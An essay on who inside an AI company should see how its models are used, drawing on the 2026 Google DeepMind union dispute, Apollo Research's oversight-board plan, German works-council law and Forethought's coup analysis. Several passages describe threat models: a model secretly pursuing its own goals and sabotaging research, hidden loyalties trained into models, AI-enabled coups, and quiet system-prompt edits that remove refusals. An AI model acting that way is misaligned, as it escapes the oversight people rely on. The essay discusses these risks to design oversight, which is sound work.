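# Who inside an AI company should know how its models are used: a small vetted committee or all staff

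## What staff could be told about model uses, and why it matters who is told

An AI company's records show who uses its models and what for. The users include paying customers, governments and the company's own researchers. Most employees see only the records related to their own jobs. In 2026, a dispute arose at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, over how much more employees should see, and whether they should see it themselves or through a few trusted colleagues. Staff in its London office tried to form what would be the first union at a leading AI developer.

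The campaign followed a contract, agreed in late April, that lets the US Department of Defense use Google's Gemini models inside classified military networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. In early May, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) backed a bid for recognition by 98%, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Recognition would mean that the employer accepts the union as the bargaining agent for around 1,000 people. The 98% is a share of people who had already joined the CWU, so it gives little idea of opinion among other staff. A DeepMind spokesperson said there had been no vote to unionise.

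The union's members wanted Google to restore its 2018 pledge, dropped in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also wanted an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body. Before the Pentagon deal, Alex Turner, a researcher who has since left, sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal that Google could have used as a counteroffer. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but no one acted on it before Google signed.

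An oversight body would let a few people watch what Google does with its AI, but the campaigners also objected that everyone else was uninformed. In ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*, an unnamed DeepMind employee wrote that the union would negotiate over "how our work is used" and complained that Google had dropped the 2018 pledge without input from DeepMind's own safety and responsibility team. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that many staff still did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating one or had signed it.

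DeepMind's leadership turned the unions down in a letter of 19 May but offered talks through ACAS, a state-backed conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). The talks did not settle the matter. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union effort, resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on UK recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a WIRED report, quotes a CWU officer's complaint that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". The company's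 spokesperson said it had acted in good faith from the outset.

By 1 December staff expected to vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts their office at 1,200 people. It is less clear what they would gain from a yes vote. When Google declined the request in May, it described it as a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Employees told Steinhorn that management now takes a similar legal position, that a union may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. If that reading holds, winning the vote would not give staff an ethics body or access to the contracts unless Google chose to grant them.

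### What the records contain

Model-use information means records of who uses a company's AI models, for what purpose, under which instructions and contract terms, and with how much computing power. A customer's name alone can mislead. Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, is publicly known. It barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). An employee who knew only that the contract existed might suppose Google could cut off a ministry that misused the service. Computing power shows the scale of use. "Data analysis" on a form could describe a trial by three analysts or a system that runs day and night over a whole population.

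Some uses involve no customers, because developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic, which had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Records from those weeks would show which teams used the model, what they used it for and how much computing power they used. Regulators will get some of this information, since laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for risk reports on internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material for such reports into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and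 governance. Its categories are meant for public documents and private filings to regulators, which leaves open what ordinary employees should be able to read.

Staff may need to see the detailed terms of a government contract to understand what it allows. The press widely repeated the phrase "any lawful purpose" from Google's Pentagon deal. TokenFeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached*, which relays a report in The Information, says the contract rules out both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also says that these restrictions are not legally enforceable and that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". An employee shown only the restrictions would conclude that the company had kept its red lines, but would probably conclude the opposite after reading the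 whole contract. The Information's report rests on a single anonymous source, so staff who want to check it need the contract itself.

A change to a model's instructions leaves even fewer traces. A deployed model usually works under a system prompt, which it receives before each user's request and which sets its role and what it should decline. By rewriting a few lines of that prompt, someone can make the model answer requests from one customer that it would otherwise refuse. The public version stays the same, so an employee who tests it will notice nothing. The Intercept, where Biddle writes, reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "Designed to Rarely Say No". A developer could meet such a request with new instructions or further training. A useful record of the change would include the old and new wording (or a description of the training), the customer it applies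 to, and the name of the person who approved it.

### What the company itself cannot see

A company can only tell staff about the model uses it has evidence of, and government contracts often limit that evidence. Many require zero data retention, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, so the provider keeps no copy of the customer's prompts or the model's answers. The company still has the contract, the account and presumably some measure of volume for billing, but it lacks the best evidence of what the customer used the model for. Classified networks make this worse. The researcher who spoke to Fortune feared that the military would deploy the systems staff help to build in ways they "cannot see or verify".

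Staff sometimes learn by chance about uses they were not told of. DeepMind employees had long suspected that the Israeli military was using their models. According to ZNetwork, a whistleblower in customer support at Google Cloud confirmed this by revealing that the military was using Gemini to analyse drone footage. Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. A support worker can learn of such a use because customers have to explain what they were doing when something broke. Staff would not have learned of it from a register that listed the account under "cloud services", however many people had access to it.

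So the choice between a committee and the whole staff matters less for some contracts than for others. When the company doesn't retain the customer's data, it can learn the most before the contract is signed, while the terms are on paper and someone can still ask what the customer wants the model for.

### Why employees' knowledge is a check on leaders

Misusing a model requires people to set up the account, alter the instructions and keep the servers running. Any of them can refuse, resign, or report the matter to a regulator or a journalist, and leaders who expect that reaction may never give the order. But this safeguard depends on people knowing what their work is used for. An engineer who improves Gemini's reading of images cannot refuse to help with drone footage if they believe the work is for photo search.

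Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. Biddle reports that she began to question her role as she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she left with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human". She also made public DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause retroactively. This is a real concession, but it concerns what staff may say and does not change the military contracts.

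Staff protests against contracts have had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition, and several resigned, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. Google did not renew the contract, but according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*, Palantir took over the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with Israel. In 2026 more than 600 employees urged Google not to sign with the Pentagon, but it did. Those employees knew enough to object but lacked the leverage to stop the deal. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and had always worked by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. Staff need to know about a project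 to apply that kind of pressure, but knowing about it does not guarantee that the pressure will work.

Automation weakens the check further. Forethought makes this argument first about governments. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, but AI systems that replace officers and officials might comply. Forethought then extends the argument to companies, whose leaders have also been limited by needing many people to carry out their decisions. Automation also leaves fewer employees to discover a use by accident. A company that hands customer support to a model loses the worker who might have noticed the drone footage.

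DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. Their skills are still scarce, and the company worries enough about departures that it has had no layoffs in years. If they are right that this claim is coming, staff can win rules about who may see what more easily today than later, and those rules will matter more once chance discoveries become rare.

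### Delegates, everyone, or both

Companies with secrets usually start with a need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their own task requires. Under such a rule, the people most likely to learn of a misuse are those carrying it out, and leaders can pick them for their willingness to take part.

Under delegated access, a small group sees the full model-use information on behalf of everyone else. The delegates might be an ombudsperson, a safety council or representatives elected by the staff. Other employees see no more than before. The ethics body that DeepMind's staff asked for would fit this description if its members could read contracts and usage records themselves, but not if they had to rely on whatever management chose to send them.

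Under universal access, every employee may see the information. A researcher who wondered whether a country's army was a customer could look it up, along with the terms, without having to persuade a committee that the question was worth asking.

In the mixed design, delegates see everything and report to all staff. If the report is one line stating that the delegates found nothing wrong, the design is effectively delegated access, whereas a report listing every contract with its terms brings it close to universal access.

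The choice among these arrangements depends on the risks of capture and leaks, the power to act, and trust. Overseers are captured when they come to serve the people they oversee, through selection, reward, pressure or habit. Leaders have fewer people to win over when the overseers are a handful of delegates rather than a staff of thousands. Leaks, the unauthorized disclosure of confidential information outside the company, become a greater worry as more people can read the records. Power to act concerns what happens after someone finds a misuse, including whether leaders can override the delegates' adverse finding and go ahead anyway. Trust concerns whether employees who have not seen the records believe the few who have.

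## The case for giving full access to a small vetted group

Delegated access means fewer readers, but each of them can read far more, and that tradeoff is much of the argument for it. Before a company shows a contract to thousands of employees, its lawyers will want to redact it. They might remove the price, the customer's name, and the paragraph explaining what the customer wanted, until staff see only a line like "cloud services". The lawyers have much less reason to redact anything if the only readers are five people who have promised secrecy.

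A company can also vet five people more carefully than it can vet a whole workforce. It can check whether a candidate owns shares in a customer, call former colleagues, and repeat the checks every year. For classified work, US law already limits access to people with a security clearance and a need to know, and clearances normally go only to US citizens. Most of DeepMind's London staff could not lawfully read any classified parts of Google's Pentagon contract. A delegate with a clearance might be able to, provided the Pentagon accepted that checking for misuse counts as a need to know. A company that wants its delegates to see classified work would have to negotiate their access before signing the contract.

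Reading the records well takes time and several kinds of training. A lawyer would notice that one clause of a contract forbids mass surveillance while another makes the ban unenforceable, which is how TokenFeed described Google's Pentagon deal. An engineer would see that three new lines in a system prompt turn off one of the model's refusals. Someone who knows the normal traffic would see that a "trial" uses as much computing power as a national service. Few employees could do all of this. If 1,000 employees each spent an hour a month on the records, their combined time would roughly equal that of six full-time people, but none of them would have enough time to read a long contract and compare it with last month's usage. Six full-time delegates would, and they would also remember last year's version of the contract.

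The records also contain other people's secrets. Customers put patient notes, legal advice and unreleased code into their prompts, and many pay for a promise that few people at the AI company will ever see them. Records of internal use show which researcher ran which model, when and for what purpose. If all staff could read those, a manager could use them to watch a subordinate. UK and EU data protection law requires a company to have a specific purpose for using personal data and to use no more than that purpose needs. A company can meet that test more easily if it gives access to a few people checking for misuse than if it gives access to all staff. Restricting access also means fewer people could leak the records, although how much safer that makes them depends on how many fewer people have access.

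A company can require a small group of delegates to read all government contracts before it signs them and to record the date they read each one. If a misuse comes out later, their colleagues can ask what they read and why they missed the problem. When all staff have access, no employee has a duty to read a new contract, and each can reasonably assume that someone better qualified already has.

All this assumes that the delegates see everything, so they need their own logins to the contract database, the usage logs, the history of changes to system prompts and the support tickets. A right to request documents would not be enough, because people can't request something they don't know exists. No one would have thought to request the Google Cloud support ticket that revealed the Israeli military's use of Gemini on drone footage.

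### Apollo Research's oversight board

In April 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which includes a detailed plan for a group of this kind. The plan covers models that a company uses internally. Stix and colleagues fear that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could sabotage the research it helps to automate. They also fear that a small group of people could use a company's internal models to gather power unnoticed, and in the worst case to overthrow an elected government. In the second case the company's own leaders may be misusing the models, so it matters a great deal who is watching them.

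The plan has two bodies. An internal deployment team, made up of technical and governance staff, does the testing and runs the controls. An independent overseeing board takes the decisions. They would work together in six steps:

1. The team tests a new model before anyone uses it in-house, with help from outside experts. It then applies whatever safeguards the company's safety policy prescribes for a model that dangerous.
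2. The team sends the board a report on the tests and safeguards, along with a system card, which describes what the model can do and what safety work the company has done on it. The board can ask for more tests or more information.
3. The board decides whether the company may use the model internally at all. If so, it writes a usage policy that sets out who may use the model and for what.
4. The board informs the team, and only then does the team open access. The team also enforces the board's limits technically.
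5. The board shares selected information with staff and with government agencies.
6. The team keeps testing the model, and the board keeps checking that people stay within the policy.

The usage policy grants access on a need-to-know basis. Cleared staff such as security researchers might have full access to the model, while the product and sales teams have limited access or none. The policy also covers AI systems that use other AI systems, since these may become the main users of a company's newest models.

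The board would have strong means of checking how models are used inside the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that it review internal usage every day for broad patterns and audit people's permissions regularly, especially after a near miss. Dashboards would track how much each person uses the model, and automatic alerts would flag unusual access, much as banks monitor their trading desks. Such a system would quickly reveal an executive running a secret project on a large share of the company's computing power, unless someone had exempted the project from logging. Every exemption should therefore go to the board as well.

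This kind of checking also works best for internal use, because the company is both supplier and user and can keep every prompt and answer. The same dashboard would show far less about a government customer that requires zero data retention. But the plan's rule that no one gets access until the board has agreed would work well for such customers. A team could assess each proposed government contract, and a board could approve its terms before the company signs. Stix and colleagues do not propose this, since their plan covers only the company's own use of its models, but it would add little to the process they describe.

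Under the plan from Stix and colleagues, staff would learn fairly little. The board could give the system card and the usage policy to employees who have access to the model, since even they may not know what it can do or how the company plans to use it. The aim is to let these employees "make informed decisions". The plan does not list employees without access as recipients, so they might learn no more than the public, who would get a general outline, such as the fact that the board exists and who sits on it. Government agencies could receive much more, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

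Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees on the board, arguing that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and so may be more willing to open further inquiries. This argument is persuasive, though limited. An employee who votes to hold back a model may lower the value of their own shares, make their manager miss a deadline and set back their friends' work. An outsider has less to lose, at least if pay from the board is not a large part of their income.

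Employees know things that outsiders don't, though, such as which code name belongs to which project, and they may have heard over lunch that a test went badly. An outside board would know a new model mainly through the team's report, and might not notice if a manager had softened it. Unlike outsiders, employees can also refuse to do the work. If an outside board approved a use that many engineers would have refused to support, those engineers might never find out. So the preference for outsiders makes sense if the board itself is meant to stop misuse, but less so if the aim is to let employees act on what they know. Adding a couple of employee seats beside the experts would change the plan little.

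Stix and colleagues add that, as models become more important to national security, government officials could sit on the board instead. That might help guard against company leaders who are plotting something, but it would be a poor safeguard against misuse by that government, which is what the DeepMind campaigners fear.

### Three kinds of delegate

Companies already have people whose jobs resemble a delegate's. Some employ an ombudsperson, who hears employees' concerns in confidence. Most large companies have internal auditors, and some AI companies have appointed safety or ethics councils. In Germany, employees' elected representatives appoint a committee that has a legal right to company information. The table compares these on four points. Its entries for the ombudsperson follow the *Standards of Practice* (2009) of the International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, and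 its entries for internal audit follow *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

| | Ombudsperson | Safety council or internal audit team | German economic committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The company | Company leaders or the board of directors | The works council, which employees elect |
| What they may see | All information in the organisation, within the law | Auditors: in principle everything. Councils: whatever their charter grants | Documents on the company's economic affairs, unless this would endanger trade secrets |
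| Whom they may tell | Leaders, about general patterns; no one, about a person's case without that person's consent, except to prevent imminent serious harm | The board of directors, or the leaders who set up the council | The works council |
| Who can remove them | The company | Company leaders or the board of directors | The works council, at any time |

On paper, the association's standards give an ombudsperson access to all information and all individuals in the organisation, as far as the law permits. The ombudsperson alone decides whether to take up a concern, and may act on something they noticed themselves. They hold no other position that might compromise their independence. The support worker who saw the drone footage could have described it to an ombudsperson without making a formal complaint or giving a name to management.

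The same standards make an ombudsperson a poor inspector, however. The job is informal by design, so ombudspeople do not conduct formal investigations, make binding decisions, or keep records for the company that identify the people who came to them. Telling the ombudsperson about a problem does not count as telling the company, so leaders could later say truthfully that no one had notified them. These rules exist to make people feel safe enough to talk. A company could add a duty to read every contract and keep a file on each, but the ombudsperson would then effectively be an auditor, and employees might reasonably wonder whether their conversations were going into the file too. It would be better to have someone else inspect the records and leave the ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

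Internal auditors are used to reading records. Their profession dates from the 1930s, and listed companies, banks and public bodies now routinely employ them. They check whether an organisation's controls work, and they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors at an AI company could examine the models themselves, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of the surrounding systems would cover usage monitoring, access to unreleased models and the detection of customers who abuse the service. Audits of decision-making would cover the safety committees, the approvals required before a release and the controls on overriding them. By doing both, auditors could find out which customers have a version of the model with weaker safeguards and who approved it.

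Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who see technical records can give better assurance, but that each person with such access is another security risk. Auditors on the payroll keep the secrets inside the company, while outside firms look more independent. As a compromise, they favour a mixed team, with a chief audit executive on staff and specialists from outside, because it is flexible. Their options for protecting the records include tiers of access, limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read, and clean rooms, which are controlled settings where auditors examine material that should not be taken out. All of these protections would also work for other delegates.

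Timing may be harder to fix. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. An annual audit could come after three new models had entered use, when a misuse might already be months old. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits. Nearly continuous auditing seems necessary for model-use information, because an altered system prompt can achieve its purpose in a week.

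Auditors also tend to measure a company against its own rules. If the rules allow "any lawful purpose", an auditor may find that a disturbing contract complies with them. A safety council or an ethics board could judge whether the company should have the contract at all, if its charter covers that question. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five things for founders of such a board to decide: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The DeepMind staff who asked for an independent ethics body would need good answers to all five, and a charter that guarantees direct access to the records.

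A company's leaders or directors normally choose ombudspersons, auditors and council members, while staff choose elected representatives. Elected representatives may know less about contracts or machine learning, and being popular with colleagues doesn't necessarily make them careful readers. German law deals with this by separating the election from the expert work.

### The German economic committee

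Employees in Germany elect works councils to represent them at their workplace. According to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025), works councils have had rights to information and consultation since a 1920 law, and later laws, especially one from 1972, strengthened those rights. The current rules are in the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), available in English on the government's law portal, Gesetze im Internet. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, sections 106 to 109 provide for an economic committee ("finance committee" in the English version), a small group that learns about the company's business on behalf of the works council.

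The committee has three to seven members, all from within the company, and at least one must sit on the works council. The others can be ordinary employees or even senior managers, and they should have the expertise and character for the job. *The Finance Committee*, a practical guide for works councils, describes an appointment process in which the works council approaches suitable people, confirms them by a simple majority and tells management who they are. Management has no say, and the staff don't hold a separate election. The works council can therefore ask an accountant or a contract lawyer to join if it wants that expertise on the committee.

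Section 106 requires the employer to inform the committee fully and in good time about the company's economic affairs, hand over the relevant documents and explain the effects on staffing. These affairs include the financial situation, production and sales, investment plans, new working methods, closures and any other plans that could substantially affect employees' interests. Section 108 provides for monthly meetings, which the employer or a deputy must attend. Members may inspect the documents, and they must report on each meeting to the works council promptly and in full.

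This might not reveal much about how the models are used. A large military contract might come up under sales. The staff side could argue that a contract which drives colleagues to resign affects employees' interests, but the company would probably reply that the law is meant to cover jobs and pay. The list can be expanded, though. An amendment that took effect in 2023 added the company's duties to watch for human rights abuses in its supply chain, an ethical subject in a list that had mostly been about business. Adding what customers do with the company's products would be a similar step.

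The employer's duty to inform has one large exception, for information whose disclosure would endanger the company's trade or business secrets. This is odd at first sight, because section 79 already requires committee members to keep such secrets. An employer who uses the exception is in effect arguing that this duty does not protect them well enough. For an AI company, the exception could cover nearly everything of interest, since customer contracts, system prompts and usage figures are all commercially sensitive. A company that copied the German rules for its own delegates should leave the exception out, or limit it to cases where it has a specific reason to distrust a particular member.

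The duty of secrecy under section 79 is narrower than many corporate confidentiality agreements. It covers only trade or business secrets that members learn through their office and that the employer has expressly declared confidential. The duty continues after a member leaves office, and a breach can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison under section 120. Members may still share secrets with the works council, whose members must also keep them.

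If DeepMind's London office, with its 1,200 people, were a single German workplace, its works council would have 15 members. An economic committee of seven would add at most six others, so no more than 21 people, less than 2% of the staff, could see the confidential information. The rest of the staff could vote the works council out at the next election, but they would be judging it partly on work they could not see.

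The German rules are strongest when an employer refuses to answer. Suppose the committee asks for a contract and management withholds it, or sends part of it three months late. The works council takes up the matter with the employer. If they cannot agree, section 109 sends the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and an impartial chair. The labour court appoints the chair if the two sides cannot agree on one. The conciliation committee can hear experts, and its ruling replaces an agreement between the parties. The ruling settles only whether the committee that asked for the information gets it, and gives nobody a veto over the contract.

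An ombudsperson or auditor whose employer refuses them a document can complain to the chief executive or the board of directors. A German economic committee can take the dispute to people whom the employer did not choose alone, which may make employers less inclined to refuse. An AI company in any country could adopt a similar arrangement by contract, naming an arbitrator to decide disputes over access. Committee members are also more independent of management because only the works council can remove them from the committee, and the Act forbids anyone to penalise or favour them because of their work. Some German companies have bribed works councillors despite this ban.

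### The safety teams due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to set up internal oversight bodies under a voluntary accord they signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed on deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the terms from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and engage an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

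*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. The internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An outside auditor also assesses the controls, and the board committee receives everyone's reports. The arrangement looks much like internal audit as Gomez and colleagues describe it. It also resembles Apollo's plan, though the accord does not give the team or the committee the power to decide who may use a model.

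Neither the accord's four layers nor the dates agreed in December specify which records the team may open. The accord covers the safety of models, not the conduct of customers. A model that refuses to help with bioweapons and never breaks into other systems could pass every check while a government used it to sort through a whole city's private messages. The team might see some usage logs, since the controls have to monitor models after deployment as well as during training, but it could do its job without reading any contracts.

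The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), that the signatories had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. The pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies are still writing their standards for January and could add access to contracts, customer-specific instructions and usage records with little extra work. Google is one of the six companies, so DeepMind's staff should soon have colleagues whose job is to check the company's controls. Under the accord, those colleagues report to a board committee, and the staff have no part in choosing them and no right to hear their findings.

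## The case for opening the information to all staff

Before the Pentagon deal, Google's employees had to rely on what a few leaders chose to tell them. One DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and had urged staff to trust them, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. On the day Google signed, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, expressed support for a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI in the middle of a routine internal newsletter, but did not mention a deal. Employees found out from news stories shared in group chats. Under universal access, any of them could have looked up the contract.

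### Forethought's argument for openness

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for wide access in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. AI systems could replace the human helpers who might refuse to take part or tell others. If AI systems also did most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no other human would need to know. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10%, though he called the number "very made up".

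Forethought recommends that AI companies share who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power, so that more people could notice an illegitimate use and stop it. For high-stakes uses, such as military work and AI research, trusted outsiders would get the full information and the public a redacted version. If preventing a power grab were the only aim, Davidson and his co-authors would ideally have companies publish everything. They accept that this could sometimes endanger national security, help people misuse the models or give away intellectual property. Even then, they would have companies inform "a significant number of employees", along with government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors would check that the information was accurate and the redactions were justified.

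This is less than universal access. The proposal doesn't specify how many employees would be a significant number or who would pick them. At a company of 5,000, it could mean 50 people or 2,000. Fifty people picked by the chief executive would be a large committee, with most of a committee's weaknesses.

Some of the proposal's own reasons support informing all staff. Forethought regards insiders, especially senior executives, as the most significant threat to a company's internal security. If that is right, executives should not choose which employees learn how the models are used, and informing everyone takes that choice away from them. A lottery, or a rule that every team sends one person, would do the same while informing fewer people.

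Misuse can also look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and people have to find a security flaw before they can fix it. Davidson told AXRP that he worries more about apparently legitimate uses of a company's computers than about rogue ones. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to look for patterns over many sessions and compare them with each user's official duties. The user's colleagues often know those duties best. Someone on the advertising team would immediately find it strange if a teammate were running thousands of copies of a model that hunts for security flaws, while a delegate might have to ask what the teammate's job was.

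Davidson's account of how coups succeed suggests another argument for openness, though he does not apply it to company records. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. A general with a tenth of the army can win if the other soldiers believe that everyone else has already joined the coup, even if most of them privately object. One common tactic is to gather the top commanders, announce that all of them have agreed, and wait while nobody speaks up. Employees who dislike a contract face a much milder version of this problem, since each may assume that the others know about it and don't mind. Unlike a confidential briefing for five delegates, a record open to all staff lets employees know that their colleagues can see it too, which makes it easier to be the first to object or to organise a joint refusal.

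The information on Forethought's list is also less intrusive than full logs. A company could show its staff who the customers are, what they say they are doing and how much computing power they use, without showing them prompts that contain patient notes or legal advice. Customers who want to keep their names secret would still object.

### What a large readership adds

A company picks committee members for the skills it expects them to need, such as contract law or computer security, but spotting misuse may depend on knowledge that nobody thought to look for. An engineer who grew up near a place named in a support ticket might see its significance when a lawyer would not. A former naval officer in the sales team might recognise an abbreviation for a targeting system. A company would not think to appoint these people to a committee for this knowledge, but they would see the information if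 it were open to all staff.

The argument is weaker where the necessary skill is easy to predict. Transformer reported that when the wording of Google's contract with the Pentagon became public, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the phrase "should not be used for" imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He added that the contract appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful purpose. Most engineers would have missed both points, but a committee with one good contract lawyer could have caught them before Google signed.

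Having many readers may also deter misuse because nobody can predict what they will check. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, written for a proposed US–China agreement on AI safety, makes this argument about the general public. It recommends publishing nearly all AI research, including the code and logs of experiments. Anyone planning a forbidden training run would then have to guess what analyses strangers might run on the logs, which would probably be much harder than outwitting "a small group of overstretched government auditors". The plan accepts a serious drawback, as it very roughly guesses that two-thirds of algorithmic advances would leak.

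An executive can learn what each member of a five-person committee usually checks and hide the evidence elsewhere, but can't do the same with several thousand employees. This argument is weaker for staff than for the public, because executives know their own employees fairly well and employees have salaries and shares to protect.

A large staff is also hard to bribe or replace. To make five delegates overlook a contract, a chief executive could promote two, wait for another two to finish their terms and find a reason to dismiss the last. Doing this to over 1,000 people at DeepMind's London offices would be far more expensive, and anyone who turned down a bribe could expose the scheme. But leaders have cheaper ways to keep a large staff quiet, such as dismissing a few protesters as a warning to the rest. The staff may also shrink as AI systems take over its work. Forethought wants employees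 to keep their influence over AI development even after a company could replace them, but a right to read the records would not by itself protect their jobs.

Finally, universal access lets staff learn of misuse directly. Under delegated access, they depend on a delegate being willing and allowed to tell them, and on believing what the delegate says. An essay in Transformer by a researcher who quit DeepMind over the Pentagon deal describes how Demis Hassabis faced a similar problem when selling the company to Google. Hassabis told a biographer that he had first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", but then chose to build trust and win a seat at the table. The essay grants that his presence may have averted something worse. But he had that seat when the company made the classified deal, which included no binding concessions to the employees who had raised ethical concerns.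 Hassabis is a poor stand-in for a delegate whose only job is to watch for misuse, because he is a chief executive with a business to run, but his case does show how little staff may learn from a well-placed insider they have good reason to trust.

Davidson also told AXRP that a company could not tell all its staff about a coup and ask them to keep quiet, because employees are part of the wider society and will talk about something so notable. If all staff had access to the usage records, plotters would have to keep their project out of them, and a colleague might notice the gap.

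Events at OpenAI offer some evidence that leaders respond when staff see part of a contract. After OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, employees pressured the company, which published selected passages and later amended the terms, according to The Irish Times (2026). Bullock wrote on X that the new language on surveillance seemed a significant improvement but did not address autonomous weapons, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI still declined to release the full agreement, so its staff could not check whether an unpublished clause weakened the published ones.

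### What staff have asked for

No staff group or writer seems to have asked for every employee to be able to look up any customer's contract, usage and special instructions. The closest demand came from Google employees in 2018, after they learned from news reports that the company had been building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, for about a year. "Google employees need to know what we're building," they wrote in a letter published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership*.

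The Google employees who signed the protest against Dragonfly, the company's censored search engine, wanted each employee to know enough to make "an individual ethical choice" about what to work on. Briefing only a committee would not meet that standard. The standard covers only a person's own work, so a search engineer would need to hear about Dragonfly, but not necessarily about a cloud contract with a foreign police force. The signers also wanted delegates, namely ombudspeople and an ethics review that included rank-and-file staff. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* quotes their call for "deliberation across the company", which suggests that they did not want the delegates to settle these questions alone. Google said in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly.

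Staff made narrower demands in 2026. In February, more than 1,000 Google employees called on leaders to "disclose all contracts and collaboration" with two US immigration agencies, according to HR Brew's *Google employees signed a petition opposing the company's ties to ICE* (2026). Fortune reported that in March, OpenAI staff and independent analysts proposed a form of delegated access, in which independent lawyers would read the full Pentagon contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

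The Google employees who wrote to their chief executive in April wanted full disclosure of current Pentagon contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). But their main demand was that Google refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The signers argued that Google could not monitor such uses, according to The Next Web. If so, opening its records to all staff would not help them learn of those uses.

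DeepMind's union organisers also want more openness about how Google deploys its AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* (2026). The demands listed in Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* include stronger whistleblower protection but not access to records for every employee, perhaps because the organisers asked for what they thought they could win.

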